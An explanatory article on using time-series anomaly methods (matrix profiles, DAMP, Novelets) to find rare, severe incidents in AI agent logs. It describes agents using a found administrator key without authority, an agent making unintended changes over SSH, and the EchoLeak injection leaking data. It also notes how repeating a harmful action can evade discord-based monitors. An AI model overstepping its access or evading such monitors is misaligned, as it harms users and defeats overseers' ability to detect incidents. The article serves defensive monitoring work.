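# Detecting rare, high-stakes incidents in AI deployment logs with time-series anomaly methods

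## What deployment logs record and why rare incidents are missed

A deployment log is the time-ordered record of what an AI system received, did and returned while in use. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks through tools such as browsers, code interpreters and payment accounts. Companies that run them collect far more logs than people can read, so they rely on software to select what people should review. The simplest software counts errors per minute, failed runs per day and the most common complaints. Counting works well for frequent problems but poorly for an event that happens in one run out of a million and does serious harm in that run, such as an agent sending a customer's private files to a stranger.

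Time-series anomaly methods compare data by shape instead of frequency. They cut a time series into short stretches, compare the stretches with one another, and report those that recur in nearly the same form (motifs) and those that resemble no others (discords). The methods are unsupervised, so they need no labelled examples of the failures sought. This is an advantage because the public record contains few such examples. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor take their cases from news articles and hold no activity logs.

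### From a single call to a trace

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, has drafted a format for AI systems. The format's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. In *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a model call records the operation, the provider and the model. It can also include the number of tokens (word fragments) read and written, why the model stopped and, if the call failed, a class of error such as a timeout. The span for a tool call records the tool's name and an identifier for the call.

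A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds a span for the agent's whole run. This span records the agent's name and version and a conversation identifier that links the messages of one session. The document's example is a question about the weather in Paris, which would produce four spans if recorded in full. The first covers the whole run. The other three, nested under it, cover a model call that requests a weather tool and supplies the location, a tool execution that returns rain at 57°F, and a second model call that turns this result into a sentence for the user. Each child span links to its parent, and the linked set is the trace. A coding agent that works for hours produces the same structure with hundreds or thousands of spans. The format is still a draft, and OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to a new repository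 for it, so field names may change.

The log omits prompts, model outputs, tool arguments and tool results unless the operator opts in, because they are often large and may contain personal data. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keeping only a reference in the span. With default settings, a log would show that an agent called a flight-booking tool and that the call ended without an error, but not which flight it booked or for whom.

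Investigators want much more than this. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs exchanged with users and tools, and says they should help trace harm to its source. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep complete inputs and outputs for every component, the model's reasoning traces, the state of each tool before, during and after use, and how the agent gained access to it. How long developers keep these records also matters. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under such a rule, records of undetected incidents are among the first to be deleted.

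In practice, logging systems record less than the investigators' list calls for. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and running costs, while fewer keep the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions that applied to an action. Missing permissions seriously weaken incident detection, because the entry for an authorised use of a credential (a password or access key) can then be identical to the entry for an unauthorised one. Wang and colleagues stress that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence the system did not record. They also cite work on cooperating agents in which private data leaked through messages between the agents even when the final output contained none, so a log of final outputs alone would have missed the leak.

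### Four ways to turn a log into something a detector can use

Detection algorithms work on numbers or symbols, so a log must be converted first. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual preparation for software logs. A parser replaces variable fields, such as identifiers, addresses and counters, with placeholders, so that many different lines reduce to one template. This makes lines comparable, but it can also remove the only field that distinguishes an incident from routine work. For example, "read key build-bot" and "read key payroll-admin" would both become "read key *".

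The simplest way to convert a log into a time series is to count events per interval, such as model calls, tool errors or tokens in each minute. Motif and discord methods apply directly to the result. The counts preserve volume and timing, so a surge in traffic or a stalled service stands out. They lose the order of events within each interval, the content of every event and the boundaries between runs, so one agent's unusual activity is hidden by the normal activity of several thousand others in the same minute.

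A sequence of event types preserves the order of events by representing each event as a symbol and a run as a string of symbols. An agent that downloads a script and then scans it for malicious code has the same event counts as one that scans first and downloads afterwards, but a different sequence. These sequences omit arguments, results and durations. Wu, Li and Khomh (2023) remark in *On the Effectiveness of Log Representation for Log-based Anomaly Detection* that this approach ignores much of the information in a log but still reflects how templates occur.

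Numerical features summarize each session as a fixed list of quantities, such as its length, token use, number of errors and number of distinct tools. In software logs the standard version is the count vector, which has one number per event type. It can reveal broken patterns that no single event shows. *Multivariate Log-based Anomaly Detection for Distributed Database* (2024) gives the example of a process that opens a file and normally closes it, so unequal counts of the two events suggest a problem. Numerical features leave out the order of events and anything else their designer did not choose to measure. A retry loop inflates several features at once, while a single short action with a stolen key may change none of them by more than one.

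A standard benchmark of logs from the Hadoop Distributed File System, a storage system for large clusters of computers, shows the extent of the loss. Xiao and colleagues counted 575,061 sessions in it, made from 29 event types, but only 589 distinct count vectors. They found that 99.96% of sessions share their count vector with at least one other, and 98.09% share their complete sequence of event types. Their procedure accounts for the possibility that sessions with the same count vector include both normal and anomalous ones. A detector that uses only counts cannot distinguish between them.

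Text embeddings keep some of the meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers, computed by a language model or a simpler word model, that places texts with similar content close together. Two differently worded error messages about a refused login can then count as neighbours, which neither counts nor symbols would allow. The difficulty comes with combining events. In the version that Xiao and colleagues tested, the vector of an event type is an average over its words, with more weight on words that occur in few templates, and the vector *s* of a session is the average over its events:

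*s* = (*n*₁*e*₁ + *n*₂*e*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*e*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the vector of event type *i* and *n*ᵢ is the number of times it occurs in the session. An event that occurs once among 100 contributes one hundredth of the result, whatever the event was. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, reports that many recent systems embed each event whole with a pretrained encoder instead of averaging word vectors. These systems still have to combine the events to judge a whole session, and plain averaging would shrink a lone event's contribution in the same way. Some systems also delete numbers and special characters before computing the embedding, as Wu and colleagues describe, and this can remove account names or amounts.

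Events that first appear after the conversion is set up pose a further problem. Xiao and colleagues fitted their representations to the first 70% of a log from Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer, and then applied them to the rest. The parser had identified 1,524 templates by the cutoff. Another 1,222 appeared later, and 55.5% of the anomalous windows in the later period contained at least one of them. The count and sequence representations mapped every new template to a single "unknown" symbol. The embedding could still use words in a new template that were already in its vocabulary, but it returned a vector of zeros if there were none. Such input can show that something new happened, but it gives a detector little information about what it was.

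It is hard to tell from this literature how much the choice of representation matters for real incidents. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) compared a detector that received embeddings of each event's text with one that received random vectors, which identify the event type but carry no meaning. The detector with random vectors scored only slightly lower on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. On those benchmarks, a detector needed little more than to know which events occurred. But the benchmarks come from conventional software that prints a limited set of messages. In the two that Xiao and colleagues used, anomalies were also far from rare, at 2.93% of sessions and 10.11% of windows. An agent's log is largely free text, and the same tool call can be harmless or disastrous depending on its arguments,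 so there is little reason to expect event types alone to be enough.

### Unusual, recurrent and severe

An anomaly is an entry unlike the rest of the data. A failure mode is a way of failing that can recur and that engineers can describe in general terms. A high-stakes incident is an event that can do severe harm even if it happens only once. Discussions of monitoring often treat the three as the same thing, partly because unsupervised detectors generally assume that the events people want to find are also unusual in the data, an assumption Wu and colleagues state explicitly.

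Anomalies, failure modes and severe incidents are different things, and a log can easily contain one without the others. When a company gives its agents a new tool, the log fills with anomalies even though nothing has gone wrong. A retry loop is a failure mode, but if it happens every hour, it is part of the log's normal pattern. One loop detector that Wang and colleagues describe therefore looks for repetition, combining repeated call patterns with the similarity of the repeated content. A severe incident may be neither unusual in form nor a known failure. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. As a sequence of event types, such a run might consist of reading an email and writing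 a response, both of which are routine for the assistant.

Ezell and colleagues adopt the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. Neither definition mentions frequency. The table classifies events by both harm and frequency, with several examples adapted from the same paper.

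| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | An agent retries a rate-limited tool in a loop; a support agent gives generic advice because it cannot reach the order history | A faulty update leads agents to make unauthorised purchases in thousands of sessions |
| **Rare** | An outdated software library breaks one unusual coding task | An agent uses a credential once without authority; an agent with remote access to a user's computer leaves it unusable |

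The case of the unusable computer really happened. The agent had SSH access, a standard means of remote control, and made system changes that its user had not intended. Frequency-based methods, which rank or report patterns by how often they occur, cover the upper row. Anomaly detectors flag runs in both cells of the lower row because they measure how unusual a run is by its distance from other data. Severity depends on what the action did in the world, so a person or an automated system still has to read the flagged runs and judge them.

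### How a single event passes through frequency-based methods

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 maintenance runs a week on its cloud servers. In one run, an agent needs access it does not have, finds an administrator's key in a configuration file, and uses it. The call succeeds and the agent finishes its task.

A rate threshold raises an alarm when some quantity, such as failed calls per minute, passes a set level. The run with the stolen key made one successful call, which does not add to the failure count. If the server had refused the key, the count would have risen by only one, well within the ordinary variation of a busy system. Lowering the threshold to a single failure would set off an alarm at every harmless timeout.

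Error counts can miss incidents in a similar way, partly because of the log format. OpenTelemetry's error field applies only when an operation ends in an error, so a harmful action that works as intended leaves the field empty. The format also favours error classes with few distinct values and provides a catch-all value, "_OTHER", for errors that the logging software has not defined. A new kind of failure can therefore be grouped with other undefined errors.

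Clustering groups similar runs and reports the largest groups, often with a short description of each. It is a good way to learn what agents mostly do and how they mostly fail, but analysts can still miss the run with the stolen key. If the representation omits the key's identity, that run joins the large cluster of normal maintenance. Otherwise, it is alone or in a tiny cluster at the bottom of a list that analysts read from the top.

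Random sampling does not favour common events, but it gives each run the same small chance of being read. A team that reads one run in a hundred has a 99% chance of missing a single harmful run. Sampling may also happen earlier, when the software decides which spans to keep. When a tool call's span opens, the only field OpenTelemetry lists as important to this decision is the operation name, which is the same for every tool. At that point, nobody knows whether the call will end in harm. A sampler that decides after the run ends has more information, but it still needs a criterion for what to keep. OpenTelemetry also provides for a separate mechanism that uploads the full content regardless of the sampling decision, so an operator who uses it could reconstruct the run later, once somebody knew to look for it.

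These methods are useful because common failures cost money and annoy users, and counting finds them easily. Some rare incidents can also be caught without pattern search. An explicit rule that reports every use of an administrator's key by a maintenance agent would catch the example incident at once, but only if someone foresaw the event and the log identifies the key. Neither counting nor explicit rules cover severe events that nobody foresaw and that happen too rarely to count.

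Time-series anomaly methods search for unusual patterns and might find rare incidents that are otherwise missed, but only if three conditions hold. The log must contain a trace of the incident, the representation must preserve that trace, and the incident must differ from ordinary runs more than most harmless oddities do. The third condition is necessary because the review budget, the number of flagged items that people or more expensive models can examine in a given time, is limited. No algorithm can pick out an unauthorised use of a key that looks exactly like an authorised use, because it fails the third condition.

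## How motif and discord discovery works

Whether an incident stands out from ordinary runs depends on how a method measures difference. For each stretch of a series, motif and discord methods find the most similar stretch elsewhere and use the distance between the two as the measure.

### From a series to a matrix profile

A time series is an ordered list of *n* readings, such as the number of tool calls an agent makes each minute. A window is a stretch of *m* consecutive readings. A window can start at any reading except the last *m* − 1, so the series contains *n* − *m* + 1 windows, and neighboring windows overlap. The analyst chooses *m* based on knowledge of the subject. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DAMP*, suggest half a second for most human actions and three days for classifying certain stars.

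An agent may follow the same routine on a busy Tuesday as on a quiet Sunday but make twice as many calls, so the two windows have the same shape at different scales. To make such windows match, the methods z-normalise each one by subtracting its mean from every reading and dividing the result by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings spread around the mean. Every normalised window then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Begum and Keogh, in *Rare Time Series Motif Discovery from Unbounded Streams*, consider comparisons without this step meaningless except in rare, well-defined cases.

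The distance *d* between two windows is the Euclidean distance between their normalised versions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding readings. The squares of *m* normalised readings always add up to *m*, so the formula becomes simple:

*d*² = *m* + *m* − 2*m*ρ, and therefore *d* = √(2*m*(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two windows. Identical shapes have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Windows with no linear relation have a correlation of 0 and a distance of √(2*m*), and mirror images have a correlation of −1 and the maximum distance, 2√*m*. *PANACHE* (Ranade, 2026) explains that a program can calculate ρ from the means and standard deviations of the two windows and the sum of the products of their readings. Fast exact algorithms update that sum as both windows slide forward, instead of recalculating it from scratch at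 each position.

A window's distance profile lists its distances to all windows in the series. The smallest entries are useless because a window has distance 0 to itself and almost 0 to the windows that start one reading earlier or later. An exclusion zone removes these trivial matches. Lu and colleagues exclude every window that starts fewer than *m* readings away, which rules out any overlap.

The matrix profile records the distance from each window to its nearest neighbour, ignoring the window itself and those that start close to it. Windows with the lowest values are motifs, since they have a near-copy elsewhere, and the discord is the window whose nearest neighbour is farthest away.

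Exact computation compares every window with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the series length (twice the data takes four times as long). At one reading per second, a month-long log contains about 2.6 million readings, which makes about 3.4 trillion pairs of windows.

### A worked example

Suppose the readings are tool calls per minute and *m* is 4. The example uses five non-overlapping windows and ignores the windows that would straddle them in a continuous series. In the first two, activity rises and falls. In the next two, an agent alternates between waiting and retrying. The last contains a sudden burst. The final column of the table shows what happens when a second burst, (1, 1, 1, 9), is added to the series.

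| Window | Pattern | Normalised readings | Nearest neighbour among five windows | Nearest neighbour among six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 2) | Rise and fall | (−1.41, 0, 1.41, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 4, 6, 4) | Rise and fall | (−1.41, 0, 1.41, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3, 1, 3) | Retries | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 6, 2, 6) | Retries | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 5) | Burst | (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73) | 1.84 | 0 |
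| (1, 1, 1, 9) | Burst | (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73) | – | 0 |

Each reading in the second window is twice the corresponding reading in the first, so normalisation makes the two windows identical. The same is true of the two retry windows. Both pairs are motifs with a distance of 0. The first burst has a correlation of 0 with the rise-and-fall windows, so its distance from them is √8 ≈ 2.83. It is closer to the retry windows, which also end on a high reading. Its correlation with them is about 0.577, so the distance is √(8 × 0.423) ≈ 1.84. None of the other four windows has a nearest neighbour this far away, so the burst is the discord.

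The second burst reaches 9 calls instead of 5 but has the same normalised shape as the first. Each burst is now the other's nearest neighbour at distance 0, so the search finds no discord. Lu and colleagues call this the twin-freak problem and show it in a recording of a patient's heartbeat with two kinds of abnormal beat. The matrix profile found an episode of ventricular tachycardia, which occurred once, but missed the premature ventricular contractions because each resembled another. This is a serious weakness in an AI deployment, because an agent that leaks data twice in the same way gets a lower anomaly score than one that leaks once, even though it has done more harm.

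Normalisation also removes information about size. After normalisation, the window (1, 1, 1, 5000) has exactly the same shape as (1, 1, 1, 5), so an agent that suddenly sends 5,000 emails in a minute can match one that sends five. A simple limit on emails per minute would catch the larger burst. Normalisation can also make a trivial change look like a burst, as in the window (100, 100, 100, 101). Analysts who use these methods on counts therefore need to check the raw values separately.

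A window of identical readings has a standard deviation of 0 and cannot be normalised. Ranade's algorithm ignores such windows, while Lu and colleagues handle them with special rules. These windows are uncommon in heartbeat recordings but would be very common in the log of a tool that agents seldom use, where most minutes have a count of zero.

### Comparing each window only with the past

The left matrix profile solves the twin-freak problem by measuring each window's distance to its nearest neighbour among earlier windows only. Its highest value marks the left-discord. In the example, the first burst scores 1.84 because the log contains no earlier burst. The second burst scores 0, but it cannot change the score of the first. In the heartbeat recording, the left profile flagged the tachycardia and also the first premature contraction. Once an analyst has the first case, a search for similar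 windows can find the later ones.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Matrix Profile XXIV*, introduced DAMP (Discord Aware Matrix Profile), an algorithm that finds left-discords without computing every distance. It relies on the fact that a window cannot be the left-discord if it has even one sufficiently close neighbour in the past. DAMP works through the series as follows:

1. It keeps a record of the highest exact score found so far, the "best-so-far".
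2. For the current window, it searches a short block of readings immediately before it. The length of the block is the smallest power of two above *m*.
3. If the block contains a neighbour closer than the best-so-far, the current window cannot be the discord. DAMP stores that distance as an approximate score and stops searching backwards.
4. Otherwise, it doubles the length of the block and searches again, if necessary back to the start of the series. If even the nearest neighbour in the whole past is farther away than the best-so-far, the current window becomes the new discord and its distance the new best-so-far.
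5. It then compares the current window with a limited stretch of later readings and crosses off every later window that is closer to it than the best-so-far. The current window lies in the past of all of these, so none of them can be the discord.
6. It moves to the next window that it has not crossed off.

The backward search begins with recent readings because patterns drift, and the best match for a heartbeat is usually the one just before it. Lu and colleagues mention an exception for activity that follows the calendar, such as daily taxi demand, which most resembles demand on the same weekday a week earlier. Office workers' use of an AI assistant probably follows the calendar too, so DAMP might have to search further back. DAMP uses powers of two for speed. The researchers' search routine took 0.025 seconds on 524,288 readings, a power of two, and 0.177 seconds with one reading fewer.

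The forward step makes DAMP at least ten times faster, but it requires readings that a live system does not have yet. An operator can set this step to zero and get a score immediately, or accept a short delay so that DAMP runs faster. Lu and colleagues call an algorithm "effectively online" if the delay has little or no effect on what people can do with the result. The cardiologists they consulted accepted a delay of two seconds for a heart patient. An agent can delete a database with one call, and an alarm that came even shortly afterward would be useful only for investigation and repair.

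On an ordinary desktop computer, DAMP processed eight million readings from a heart monitor, about 17 hours of data, in 22.3 seconds. A search of weather and energy data with 1.14 billion readings took 2.06 days. The "trillions of datapoints" in the papers' titles is a total over many runs. The researchers hid a subtle anomaly in the first 100,000 readings of a series of 100 million and repeated the search more than 16,000 times, for a total of 1.648 trillion readings. DAMP ranked the anomaly first every time. However, the other 99.9 million readings came from the same mathematical model and contained nothing new, unlike an AI deployment log, which constantly acquires harmless new patterns as users, tools and models change.

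DAMP's speed also depends on the data. In the worst case, it searches the whole past for every new reading. Lu and colleagues report that more than 99.999% of backward searches ended after the first block on their real-world datasets, which were largely physical measurements with regular cycles. A log with more variety would probably need longer searches. However, DAMP's running time was also roughly proportional to the length of the data on their random series of just over a billion readings, which had no cycles.

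If an operator asks DAMP for the three strongest discords, only the three highest peaks in its output have exact values. Other peaks can be side effects of searches that stopped early, and in one example a prominent secondary peak marked a stretch whose true score was below average. A team that can review 50 windows must therefore ask for 50 discords at the start, rather than ask for one and read down the list. DAMP also misses sudden drops in noise, because smooth windows tend to be fairly close to all other windows, so an agent whose irregular activity turns smooth could escape notice.

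Every series has a highest discord score, so a discord search always returns something, even when nothing is wrong. The operator therefore needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lu and colleagues generated 200 random series, inserted an anomaly in half of them and chose the score that best separated the two groups. They then tested it on 128,000 new series, again with an anomaly in half. It caught 91% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 8.6% of the clean series. The researchers had deliberately made this test difficult by shortening the anomaly until about 10% of the results were wrong. The rates also do not predict performance on logs, where far fewer than half of the series contain an incident.

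The twin-freak problem has also affected published comparisons. In an expanded version of the 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues report that an author of a large benchmark told them privately that his team had put repeated anomalies in many of the series to lower the matrix profile's scores. An attacker who understood the method could do the same by repeating a harmful action. This would not work against left-discords, because the first attempt would keep its score.

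### Why the most novel window may not matter

Comparing windows only with the past creates a different problem, as the worked example shows. When the first retry window arrives, the log contains only rise-and-fall windows, and its distance to them is 2.83. The burst later scores 1.84, because by then the log contains something a little like it. The retry pattern therefore ranks above the burst, even if the retries were routine and the burst was an agent copying a customer database.

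Lu and colleagues monitored the vibration of a milling machine as it cut through a piece of cast iron and into the steel jaws of the vice holding it, an error that can cause up to $20,000 in damage. DAMP's score was highest when the material changed, but it also rose when the cutter changed direction, which was harmless. They proposed pausing the machine at each alarm until an operator confirms that all is well. In three years of wind measurements from the New York area, the top discord was a stretch of constant readings, and the researchers found no report of unusual weather on that date. A search of computed positions of the sun found a software error that apparently left the sun's position unchanged on 29 February.

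DAMP can reduce the number of trivial alarms by treating an initial part of the series as a normal warm-up period and scoring only what follows. If the warm-up in the example included the first four windows, the burst would be the top discord. But DAMP would also not score any incident during the warm-up, and later incidents of the same kind would have a close match in the past, which would lower their scores.

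Lu and colleagues describe two variants that change which data each window is compared with. One, Golden DAMP, uses a fixed collection of acceptable behaviour that engineers have selected. This avoids a contaminated warm-up, and repeated incidents remain unusual as long as nobody adds them to the collection. However, the collection must cover every acceptable pattern, which is feasible for a factory with a few recipes but much harder for agents that accept requests in ordinary language.

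The other variant, X-Lag-Amnesic DAMP, searches only the most recent *X* readings. This helps when normal behaviour changes over the day. The researchers give the example of a food-processing line that runs hot at night. Its readings would be normal at midday and look unusual only when compared with the last hour or so. However, a harmless pattern counts as new again if it last occurred more than *X* readings ago. With a limit of one week, a monthly billing job would raise an alarm every month.

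### Patterns that recur only a few times

Some failures are rare motifs, patterns that recur but not often. An agent might corrupt a customer's records in the same way five times a year, which is too few times for an error count to reveal and too many for an ordinary discord search to find. A matrix profile of the full year would show these failures, but a live system may not be able to keep a year of data in fast memory.

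Begum and Keogh studied how to find such patterns with limited memory. They observed that most users don't need to find the single closest pair. A pattern that occurs ten times forms 45 pairs, and finding any one of them reveals it. But the system must hold two occurrences in memory at the same time. They calculated that if one in 100 windows contains the pattern, a system with room for only two windows must see 46,049 windows to have a 99% chance of doing so. The number falls to 2,857 with room for 20 windows, and to 918 with room for 100.

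The rule for discarding old windows also matters, because a system that always drops the oldest window and has a seven-hour memory will never find a pattern that occurs exactly every eight hours. Random discarding avoids this. Begum and Keogh improved on it with a "sticky" memory that keeps promising windows longer. Their program converts each window to a short string of letters and records the string in a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether a string has probably appeared before. The first occurrence of a pattern leaves only this record. When a second occurrence produces the same string, the program stores the window itself and makes it less likely to be discarded. A third occurrence can then match the stored window.

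In tests with patterns that made up between one in 100 and one in 100,000 windows, this method needed on average about one sixth as many windows as random discarding. The researchers also inserted ten calls of a white-crowned sparrow into a ten-hour recording of environmental sounds, with memory for one window in 4,000. They estimated that the method would detect the bird on 98 nights out of 100. However, the method needs three occurrences, which is a serious drawback for severe incidents. It could help engineers discover a failure mode that has gone unnoticed for months, but it could not warn them of the first case.

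Novelets need only two occurrences. Mercer and Keogh, in *Matrix Profile XXV*, define a Novelet as the first instance of a new behaviour that later recurs. Their example is the black swan. It was an anomaly to the first European who saw one in 1697, but within days, after further sightings, it was just a new kind of bird. Nobody can recognise a Novelet when it first appears, because it might turn out to be unique. At the second occurrence, the method compares two distances:

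emergence score = (distance to established behaviour − distance to earlier new data) / √(2*m*)

A reference series defines established behaviour, and the "earlier new data" are the readings received since monitoring began. The method caps both distances at √(2*m*) and sets negative scores to 0. A window scores high when it is unlike anything in the reference series but very like something recent. Suppose the first four windows of the worked example form the reference series. The first burst scores 0 because there is no earlier burst to match. The second is 1.84 away from established behaviour and 0 away from the first burst, so it scores 1.84/2.83 ≈ 0.65. The program then adds the first burst to the established patterns, so a third burst raises no alarm.

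This behaviour suits a team that wants one alert for each new failure mode, soon after it starts to recur. The second burst, which hid both bursts from the ordinary matrix profile, now triggers the alarm. An analyst still has to choose a threshold for the score. Mercer and Keogh also point out that if Monday's log becomes the reference series for Tuesday, a pattern that occurred once on each day will go unreported. A Novelet may also be harmless or beneficial. When a company updates its agents, every new routine will appear as a Novelet the second time an agent carries it out.

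### Choosing the window length

All these results depend on the window length, *m*. As Ranade explains, a window that is too short breaks an event into fragments, while one that is too long mixes the event with its surroundings. A runaway loop may last 20 seconds and a slow data theft several weeks, so no single length suits both.

For data with a regular cycle, Lu and colleagues estimate the length of one cycle by eye and set *m* to about 90% of it. They report that doubling or halving this value usually leaves the detected anomalies unchanged. They also wrote a short program that chooses *m* automatically by finding the delay at which a series best matches a shifted copy of itself. Both methods assume that the data repeat at a steady rate. Total traffic often has a daily cycle, but a single agent's run may have none.

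A more general solution is to search a range of lengths. The resulting set of matrix profiles, one for each length, is called a pan matrix profile. Existing exact methods compute each profile separately, so searching 51 lengths takes about 51 times as long as searching one. Ranade's algorithm, Panache, searches the whole range for motifs in one pass. It describes each window by a few frequency components, which are the strengths of the slow and fast oscillations that make up the window's shape. When a new reading arrives, Panache updates these numbers instead of recomputing them. It then groups windows with similar components and compares only windows in the same group or in closely related groups. It eliminates most of the remaining pairs by quickly calculating their minimum possible distance, then computes exact distances for the rest.

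Panache saves more time by keeping this index only for every second length. Ranade found that a true motif typically stays a best match over about eight consecutive lengths, so a search that skips every other length should still find it. After the main pass, the program checks lengths and positions close to the best candidates.

Ranade tested Panache on ten public datasets in 17 configurations with exact reference results. It recovered the 20 strongest motifs in every configuration, 340 in total. It found 310 of them at the same position as the exact method, and for the other 30 it found a different window with nearly the same distance. On five million readings and 51 lengths, Panache took 6.0 minutes, compared with 7.95 hours for the fastest exact program on the same kind of processor and 38.3 minutes for a version on a high-end graphics chip. It needed 35.5 gigabytes of memory, and memory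 use grows with the length of the log. Ranade, the algorithm's sole author, reported these results himself and built the series of five million readings by repeating a shorter one.

Panache does not compare all pairs of windows, so it may overlook a window's true nearest neighbour and record too large a distance. This is safe in a motif search, where the worst result is a missed match, but in a discord search it would make an ordinary window appear isolated and produce a false alarm. Ranade names MADRID as the counterpart for discords. Lu, Keogh and three co-authors presented it in 2023 as a parameter-free algorithm for anomalies of all lengths. They also described it as "anytime", meaning that users can stop it early and still get a usable answer.

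Searching many lengths also requires a fair way to compare scores, because distances increase with window length. Two unrelated windows are 2.83 apart if they have four readings each and 28.3 apart if they have 400. Dividing by √(2*m*), as Mercer and Keogh do for Novelets, makes both distances 1.

### Searching several series together

An agent's log can yield many series, such as model calls, files read and data sent out. The simplest approach is to search each one separately. Lu and colleagues believe this is often enough, since most serious problems show up clearly in at least one series. But an incident may consist of two ordinary events that happen at the same time. For example, an agent that reads many customer records may be preparing a report, and one that uploads a lot of data may be making a backup, but an agent that does both in the same minute could be leaking data.

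DAMP can search for such combinations. For each earlier position, it adds the current window's distance in one series to its distance in the other, and it takes the smallest sum as the score. A window therefore scores low only if both series resembled it at the same earlier time. Lu and colleagues tested this on two artificial series in which square waves appeared occasionally, but only once in both at the same time. Separate searches picked out a noisy stretch in each series and missed the coincidence, which the combined search ranked first. When they combined wind speed and humidity for the New York area, the top discord was 28 May 2019, the date of a severe thunderstorm with large hail. That date did not rank first in either series alone. The combined search took about three times as long as a search of one series.

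Addition is one simple option among several, and it probably works less well as the number of series grows. If an incident affects two series out of 50, ordinary variation in the other 48 can easily outweigh the incident's effect on the sum.

Analysts can also compare one series with another instead of combining them. Many agent runs are short, and a pattern that occurs once in a run may be routine across thousands of runs. The AB-join is a version of the matrix profile that finds each window's nearest neighbour in a different series. Mercer and Keogh use it to compare new data with established behaviour. Analysts could use it to compare a new agent run with a collection of earlier runs and find the parts that have no close match.

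### Sequences of events

The distance formula requires numbers whose differences are meaningful, and tool names have no natural numeric values. If an analyst assigned 1 to "read", 2 to "edit" and 3 to "send", the formula would treat "read" as further from "send" than from "edit", purely because of the numbering.

A common alternative is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Mercer and Keogh use it to illustrate Novelets with strings of text. The sequences "read, edit, test, send" and "read, edit, delete, send" have a Hamming distance of 1, because replacing a test with a deletion counts the same as any other single change. The measure is also sensitive to shifts. If an agent reads twice before editing, it produces "read, read, edit, test", which differs from the first sequence in three of four positions. Edit distance, which counts the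 insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, is 2 for this pair but takes longer to compute.

Parts of these methods also work on event data. DAMP's test for which windows cannot be the discord works with any symmetric distance measure, but its fast search routine works only with Euclidean distance. Exact repeats are easier to find in events than in measurements. Begum and Keogh note that programs can test discrete items for equality and look them up in a table, which makes the search for rare patterns much simpler. A monitoring system could store every sequence of five tool calls it records and flag any that it has not recorded before.

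Such a system would probably flag far too much. With 30 tools, there are 24.3 million sequences of five calls, so harmless new ones would keep appearing for a long time. Hamming distance does little to rank them, because it has only six possible values for windows of five calls, from 0 to 5, and many windows will tie for the highest score. The system would also miss any incident that follows a familiar sequence, because a window with a distance of 0 cannot be a discord. That would rule out nearly every session in the Hadoop benchmark described earlier.

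## What statistics allows when incidents are rare

Any detector that flags unusual sessions will flag some harmless ones. When incidents are very rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real incidents it flags by hundreds to one, even if the detector rarely misclassifies a session.

### Why most alarms are false

Precision, the share of alarms that are true incidents, depends on the base rate π (the share of sessions that are incidents), the recall *r* (the share of incidents that raise an alarm) and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of ordinary sessions that raise one). True alarms make up a fraction π*r* of all sessions, and false alarms a fraction (1 − π)*f*. Therefore:

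precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions, of which 5 are incidents, and the detector has 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It flags 4 of the incidents and about 1,000 of the 999,995 ordinary sessions, so its precision is 4/1,004, or 0.4%. Perfect recall would raise this only to 0.5%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 4 in a million, 250 times lower, for half of the alarms to be true.

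*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows that when computer break-ins are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. It starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then considers a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be.

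Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch at least half of the intrusions. He also believed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to check. He acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the formula holds for any others.

An operator also learns almost nothing from the absence of an alarm. In the example, 998,996 sessions raise no alarm and one of them is an incident, so a session without an alarm has a 99.9999% probability of being harmless, up from 99.9995% before the detector ran.

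The false-positive rate also depends on what the detector scores. Motif and discord methods score windows, and one session may contain many. If a session has 200 windows and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the session has an 18% chance of at least one. The company would then receive about 180,000 flagged sessions instead of 1,000. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring windows overlap and their errors tend to coincide, but a detector's false-positive rate per window can still be far lower than its rate per session.

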